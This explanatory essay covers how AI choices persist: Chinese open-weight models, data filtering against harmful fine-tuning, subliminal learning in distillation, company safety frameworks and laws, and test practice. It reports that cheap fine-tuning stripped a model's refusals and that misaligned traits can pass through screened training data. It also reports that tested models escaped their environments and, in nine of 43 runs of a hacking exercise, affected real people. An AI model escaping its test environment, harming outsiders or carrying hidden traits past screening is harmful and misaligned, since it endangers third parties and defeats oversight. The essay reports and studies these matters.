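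The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the new warning is that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

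The evidence for "years" comes mainly from the comparison with earlier technologies. In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen use that timescale for those technologies but write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". The companies' own answers also suggest months or less. DoorDash told investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

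Companies have switched in the other direction, apparently without much trouble. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the startup Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools in favour of DeepSeek's models. If firms can adopt a Chinese model that fast, many can probably leave it fast too, provided a comparable alternative exists. The chairmen concede that American developers had yet to match the combination of price, performance and flexibility that draws businesses to Chinese models. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but a ban without a good substitute would be expensive.

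The chairmen argue more convincingly that the models are hard to find. An inspector could count Huawei's radios on their towers, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base from China's Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent developer identified it. Even DoorDash, which employs many software engineers, based its estimate only on the models it knows it has. A hospital or small business that bought a product containing such a model might not know that it had anything to replace. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from.

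China may also stop supplying the newest models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argues that its most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. American firms could keep their existing copies, but these would soon be out of date. That would give firms a reason to switch to other models, much as SDXL's release gave artists a reason to switch from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

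### Building safeguards in before release

Copies of an open-weight model keep its abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu initially refused about 95% of requests in a safety test, but further training at an estimated cost of $4,400 cut this to between 3% and 6%. Most safeguards are vulnerable to this because developers train them in after the model has acquired the dangerous knowledge, and more training of the same kind can undo them.

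In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models from the start by filtering their training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered the data for some of them. A program flagged every document containing at least two listed terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main dataset. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents during the final stage of training and let the harmless ones through. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

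The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. The researchers then trained them on the missing material. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

That is a large improvement, though not a permanent barrier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands for little extra money. Suitable text may be harder to get. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need more specialised knowledge.

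Filtered models can also still use information supplied in a prompt, and they answered well when the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both retraining and supplied information at once. The models were small and weak by commercial standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

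Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping out facts than behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise technical facts, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text.

Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter removed images that many lawful users wanted, and they could go back to version 1.5 because nobody could recall it. A filter for weapons knowledge should meet less resistance, since few customers would miss the material. But it doesn't affect models that were released before developers adopted it, and anyone determined to misuse AI can choose one of those or a model from a developer that doesn't filter. Fast progress helps in this case because the filter protects people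 more as unfiltered models fall behind.

### How distillation works

A model's traits can also outlast it through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a capable model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. If the developer can see the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, it can also train the student on those probabilities, which give the student much more information than the answers alone.

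Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they can also distill a competitor's model. The House chairmen, citing federal investigations, wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models on a large scale. In July 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee had already highlighted a White House official's statement that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for this purpose.

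The student learns whatever traits appear in the teacher's answers, which can include its style, its mistakes and its way of refusing requests. A developer can remove answers that show unwanted traits before training, but researchers found in 2025 that this may not be enough to keep the student from learning them.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues called their finding subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic procedure:

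1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
3. They train the student on thousands of the remaining lists, without ever mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. In one of the original experiments, a small OpenAI model chose owls 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls. Harmful traits could be transmitted the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher misaligned, its student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations. Students of normal teachers almost never gave harmful answers.

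Teacher models largely stopped passing traits to student models when the two came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, but OpenAI had trained both from the same starting parameters.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher is the base model after a small change d to its parameters. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about J × d, where J is a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. Let the student start from the same base and take one small training step toward the teacher's output. In the simplest case this changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of Jᵀ × J × d, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying that step by d shows whether it points the same way as the teacher's change:

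d · (Jᵀ J d) = |J d|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change and will usually point at least partly toward it. This is true whether the input is about cats or numbers. The argument does not determine how much of any particular trait will transfer, and it depends on the changes being small. It also fails if the student starts from different parameters, because the same change d may then have an entirely different effect.

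Subliminal learning seems to depend on a small part of the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that traced the effect mainly to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. When researchers excluded those positions from training, most of the effect disappeared.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depended heavily on details of the training. It was strongest with medium-sized LoRA add-ons and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the instruction placed before each conversation. After one training run, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when this instruction was the same as in training and 12.9% when it was missing, compared with 8.9% before training. They concluded that the effect is an unstable way to pass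 on behaviour.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about LoRA because they produced the effect by training all the parameters of a much smaller model. They also found some transfer between different models. They tried many training settings and counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students had learned from a teacher without the preference. The median rise in the table covers only the runs they counted.

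| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely produce so many successful runs, even in the last row, so a shared base is not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The same-model row is for Pythia; for OLMo the median rise was 9.6 points. The models were tiny by current standards, mostly with 160 million parameters.

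Results from larger models are mixed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Part of this gap may be due to Llama itself, because Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

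*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit when testing a skill instead of a preference. The teacher, a Qwen model, learned to count letters, and students were then trained on its answers to general instructions. A Qwen student became better at counting letters, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student built on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a Nemotron student whose teacher had not learned the skill.

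### Spread within a family and across the industry

This evidence supports concern about model families more than about the industry. Thousands of developers adapt the same few open-weight bases. If one of them trains a Qwen model on another Qwen model's output, both conditions for strong transfer may be met, and screening the text may not catch a bad trait. A company that distils its new model from its old one runs the same risk if both began from the same parameters. If it trains a new base from scratch, as developers sometimes do, hidden transfer becomes much weaker.

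Competitors usually build on different base models, so subliminal transfer through numbers is unlikely to spread a trait far among them. But developers who distil a rival's model mostly want its prose and code. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one group that found traits could pass between model families through filtered natural language, and another that found language carried traits to a different model more readily than numbers did. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

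However, the experiments above measure only one transfer from teacher to student, and the student usually learns from nothing else during fine-tuning. A commercial developer would mix the teacher's answers with other data and then train the model further, which could weaken or remove an inherited trait. To last decades, a trait would have to survive many rounds of this process, which these experiments do not test. Visible habits could more plausibly persist, because each developer may copy them on purpose or see no reason to remove them.

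A record of which models supplied the training data would help developers judge the risk and trace later models if they discovered a bad trait. The bill of materials that the House chairmen propose could list these models alongside the base model. However, a company that had copied a competitor's answers through fake accounts would be unlikely to list that competitor's model.

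## Company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

AI companies deliberately copy one another's safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need if it became dangerous in particular ways. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote similar documents, and by the end of 2025 the European Union, California and New York had adopted rules that follow the same pattern. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy's strictest promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

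### How a safety framework works

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta and found that they increasingly share a structure. The rules on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show how it works:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, in this case helping people to make weapons.
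2. It sets a threshold. Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
3. It tests its models for signs that they are near the threshold.
4. It attaches safeguards to the threshold. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and security measures against theft of the model.
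5. It publishes the framework and reports on the results.

Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. The company first activated this set of safeguards in May 2025. The form is attractive because people who disagree about whether a model will ever be that dangerous can still agree on what a company should do if it is.

Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks with international risk management standards, which other industries have used for decades. The frameworks address dangers specific to advanced AI, and companies can revise them quickly, whereas ISO reviews its standards only every five years. But companies often don't explain why they set a threshold where they did, or how crossing it relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. Two companies' frameworks can therefore have the same five steps but provide very different levels of protection.

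### From one company to several governments

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, companies at a summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks and to withhold any model whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. Twenty companies have signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine such texts.

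Governments then turned the practice into rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework.

Anthropic says its policy encouraged competitors to adopt similar standards and helped inform these laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation. That is broadly right, but Anthropic did not invent every part of these frameworks. Two months before its policy appeared, several AI companies had agreed to test their models for biological and cyber risks, as the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records. According to CSIS, the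 same few companies, academics and campaigners took part in one negotiation after another. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier California bill and then led the group that wrote the European Code's measures for reducing risk.

A threshold chosen early can outlast the order that set it. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used 10^26 computing operations in training as the threshold for a very powerful model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York put the same number into their laws later that year.

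### What the laws kept and left out

| Clause | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, assess risks and reduce them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect models from theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Within 2–15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
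| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use outside evaluators | Optional | Yes, with exceptions | Only disclose whether used | Only disclose whether used |
| Withhold a model that is too dangerous | Yes | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No | No |

The last row shows the most important difference. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". California's SB 53 instead requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it applies safeguards in response to its assessments, but leaves those choices to the developer.

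Earlier versions of both laws were stricter. An early version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk and required outside evaluation. The version the governor signed had neither provision. California's legislators added an evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. CSIS attributes these changes largely to industry opposition.

CSIS suggests that the final, milder version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved toward it. A plausible mechanism is that when several states accept much the same document, a company can comply with all of them at little extra cost, which gives each new state a reason to copy the others. But SB 315, a bill Illinois approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation. A legislature could therefore start from the common form and still add a demanding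 clause that California had rejected.

The American laws also apply to few developers. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. It defines catastrophe as harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since Anthropic has no model on that list but publishes a document to comply with SB 53. The EU applies its strictest duties starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the SB 53 threshold, and can extend them to smaller models.

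### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

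For the most capable systems, Anthropic's own plans fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. If AI could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal or misuse the model. Its own plans are to do ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely, and publish risk reports with outside review. These steps are useful, but a company could take all of them and still be unable to make that argument.

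Anthropic's main reason is what it calls a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave three other reasons in the announcement:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
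- The American government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules.
- A single company could not meet the highest security standards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

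Only some safeguards pose the problem railroads faced with automatic couplers, where the benefit depends on what other companies do. A pause, for example, does much less if competitors continue. A filter on Claude makes Claude harder to misuse whatever other companies do, so Anthropic could reasonably treat the two differently.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk. It makes no such promise when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when the commercial pressure to continue is likely to be greatest. In later versions, the company says that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

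Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some critics now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reports that the statement accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and that the organisers also cited the February change. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

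The critics have a good point. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because competition would have created that disadvantage. Its argument also depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers, which is hard to test and suits the company. However, in April 2026, two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws, and gave it only to vetted organisations. CSIS notes that no authority could have forced the company to do this. Anthropic's decision shows that a company can act cautiously without a binding commitment, but nobody outside the company could have counted on that caution in advance.

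### How the frameworks have changed

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the ninth version in less than three years. These are some of the main changes:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next level of safeguards in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
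| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | A trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees need be shown unredacted risk reports | The company must disclose when it redacts the public version |

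Some of the loosening corrected rules that had worked badly. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and admitted that one round was three days late. For other changes, convenience is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to the harms in question.

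The threshold for automated AI research has been especially unstable. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 replaced it with a new threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July to specify that AI does not cross it by merely keeping progress from slowing down. A threshold is a weak trigger for a costly step like a pause if the company has to keep redefining it as its models get closer.

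Other companies have also changed their terms. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic later made a similar argument about competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both kept their frameworks but changed the dangers they track under them in opposite directions. OpenAI removed persuasion in the April revision, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later.

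Outside ratings show that the frameworks vary in quality. CSIS cites one tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave its top-rated company 34%. These scores depend on the raters' criteria, but they suggest that having a framework is weak evidence of good protection.

### The White House Accord

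On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, which includes not hacking into other systems. An internal team should check the controls, an independent outside auditor should assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee both.

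The Accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their test environments. It creates no legal duties, though it says governments may eventually write the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

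The Accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It met the companies on 3 December and agreed the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
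| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check whether it is following the Accord |

The Accord is closer to the way large companies check their accounts than to Anthropic's original policy. None of its four layers sets a capability threshold, ties a safeguard to one, or requires a company to publish its results. The Accord therefore starts a second form of safety framework, though the two can work together. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and the companies' existing frameworks are the most obvious candidates.

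The new form includes the outside check that California and New York removed from their bills, which could be an important improvement. How much it helps depends largely on who the auditors are and what they are allowed to see. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies' control over their own safety rules to Boeing employees doing much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. They want evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay would not meet that test, but they could still find problems that an internal team had missed or played down.

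The timetable is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. American railroads had agreed on a coupler six years before Congress required one, so everyone knew what compliance would look like. Under the Accord, each company could hire its auditor on time and write standards it already meets.

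### Has the law now fixed a minimum?

Those who see the laws as a floor can cite specific obligations. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that lost interest in safety could no longer simply delete its framework, as it could have in 2024.

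However, this floor is mostly procedural. A developer could raise its threshold for a dangerous capability, explain why, and remain within the law. Anthropic also handles the legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing its legal commitments. SB 53 does not require developers to pause, so Anthropic did not breach it in February 2026 by dropping its promise to do so. The EU's Code goes further by having signatories proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, but they still choose most of the criteria.

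The evidence suggests that safety frameworks have become hard to remove, though their contents are still easy to change. Even a federal law might preserve them. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would block state laws on AI development for three years but has the same core requirements as the laws it would displace.

Some flexibility is sensible, because a law that had fixed the tests and safeguards of 2023 would have been written for chatbots, before AI agents could write software and act on their own. But the same flexibility lets a company change its framework to suit its commercial interests. Outside evaluation, of the kind Illinois requires, is one way to tell whether a change reflects new technology or those interests, without fixing the framework's contents in law.

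### Licensing and liability

A government could instead have required a licence before a company trained or released a powerful model. OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023. California's SB 1047 would have gone well beyond requiring publication, though it did not require a licence. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, and let the attorney general sue when a developer's violation caused death or serious damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

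Frameworks may have helped crowd out these options. They gave politicians something to enact that companies already did, whereas a licensing agency would need money and staff able to judge the most advanced models. But industry opposition and the change of administration in Washington could also explain the outcome, and both would have occurred without frameworks. Ordinary liability law still applies, and a published framework might even help an injured person in court, as evidence of the precautions the company itself considered necessary.

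Governments are also still pursuing other approaches. Virginia and Connecticut have passed laws under which independent organisations verify the safety of AI systems. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered requiring companies to prove that models with major security implications were safe before release, but its June order only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. On 12 June, however, the government blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This restriction was much harsher than anything in SB 53, and it was imposed through export controls, a power the government had held long before any AI company wrote a safety framework.

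## How AI systems are tested

Since the 1970s, carmakers have tested how well cars protect people mainly with dummies modelled on an average man. No AI test has lasted nearly as long. Developers tend to drop a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) within a few years, once models do well on it. Testing practices change more slowly. For example, developers still run most safety tests themselves shortly before release and report average scores from single attempts.

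### The average man in the crash test

General Motors introduced the Hybrid III crash test dummy in 1976. It represents a man about 5 feet 9 inches tall and about 172 pounds. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, accepted it in 1986 as a way to prove that a car met the frontal crash rules, and later required it.

NHTSA's rules specify each approved dummy's drawings and how its parts must respond to a blow, so a laboratory can't substitute a better dummy on its own. Laboratories have also bought the dummies and trained staff to calibrate them. The past data may be hardest to replace. A dummy records only forces and movements, such as how far its chest is squeezed, and researchers had to use tests on human cadavers to work out what injury each reading implies. They would have to repeat much of that work for a new dummy, and its readings would not be directly comparable with decades of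 old ones.

NHTSA added a female dummy when it rewrote its airbag rules in 2000. The dummy is about 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds, so it represents a very small woman. Engineers made it largely by scaling down the male design. It sits in the passenger seat in the frontal test used for the government's star ratings, while the male dummy sits in the driver's seat. No American rule requires a dummy of a woman of average size.

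Injury studies find that women are at greater risk than men in car crashes, but their estimates differ. Bose and colleagues (2011) estimated that belted female drivers had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, later found that much of the difference was because women drove smaller cars and were more often in the car that was struck, though women still suffered more leg injuries in similar crashes. NHTSA estimated in 2022 that women were about 18% more likely than men to die in a similar crash in cars from before 2010, and about 6% more likely in newer ones. Better belts and airbags therefore seem to have helped women a good deal, even though engineers developed them mostly with male dummies. Nobody knows how much sooner the difference would have narrowed with a better female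 dummy.

In November 2025, almost half a century after the Hybrid III dummy appeared, the US Department of Transportation released the design of a female crash test dummy, the THOR-05F. It has more than 150 sensors, and its designers based its shape on women's bodies instead of shrinking a man's. It still represents a small woman, and NHTSA had to complete a rule adopting it before using it in the star ratings.

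### Eighteen months of SWE-bench Verified

AI benchmarks are replaced much faster. MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 2020, was the usual way to compare language models for several years. Models were scoring over 90% on MMLU by the time the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other contributors (2026) described a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

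SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, is the best-documented example of a retired test. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of its problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The benchmark served partly to assess safety because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a model's ability to do software engineering work unaided helped determine its risk level under the company's safety framework.

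In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests reject correct answers. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one hidden test rejected working fixes that didn't use a particular function name. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the model had not been asked to fix.

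These flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 out of 500). If all of them were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible.

The second reason is that models had seen some of the answers. The projects and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification number. This shows that the scores had become unreliable, but not how much memorization raised each model's score.

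Unlike a railroad that wanted a new coupler, OpenAI could leave the benchmark without waiting for anyone else. It moved to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Not everyone left at once. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed", but its *SWE-bench Verified* records an update to Epoch AI's version of the test on 6 March 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

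### One attempt at each question

The habit of reporting average accuracy from single attempts comes from earlier machine learning research. A program that sorted pictures into categories normally gave the same answer for the same picture, so one attempt was enough. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so they may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Developers also have a financial reason to keep the old method, because running a test several times costs several times as much.

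An average score can hide failures that matter to someone who relies on the model. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete the whole job without a mistake only about 74% of the time (0.97 to the tenth power).

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of unreliability on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and tested 18 models on them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated attempts. Each of the five solved at least one variant in every group at least once,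 so they mostly had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they preferred questions where a failure would look absurd. The result therefore does not show that leading models fail one in seven easy questions in ordinary use. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a model that handles only text might do much better. But the drop between the two scores was measured on the same models and the same questions, and an ordinary benchmark would have reported only the higher score.

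Kelly and colleagues also provide some evidence that the habit of running tests only once persists. They found that few leading benchmarks measure consistency over repeated attempts, and they knew of none that combined this with close variants for basic tasks in both text and pictures. Researchers have long known how to repeat a test, so the obstacles seem to be cost and custom.

### The model without its safeguards

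People normally use a model as part of a larger system, which may include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on the tools the model can use, and staff who watch for misuse. Most benchmarks leave out these parts because researchers wanted to compare models, and a comparison is clearer when nothing else differs. Kelly and colleagues excluded outside tools for this reason, although their benchmark departs from another common testing practice.

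Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards when they measure its hacking ability, a practice that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls standard. Developers need to know the worst the model could do, because thieves who stole it could run it without the safeguards and a clever user might get around them.

However, such a test can't show whether the safeguards protect anyone in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In May 2025, the company had introduced filters against requests for help with biological weapons, but for eleven months they did not run on contractors' conversations. Even perfect tests of the model and the filters would have missed this, because the company had failed to apply the filters everywhere.

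Testing without safeguards can also itself be dangerous. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Internet access had been standard in the institute's tests of this kind, but no longer is. One clear incident changed a testing practice within months, whereas decades of injury figures had much less effect on the choice of crash dummy.

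### Tests before release, and who runs them

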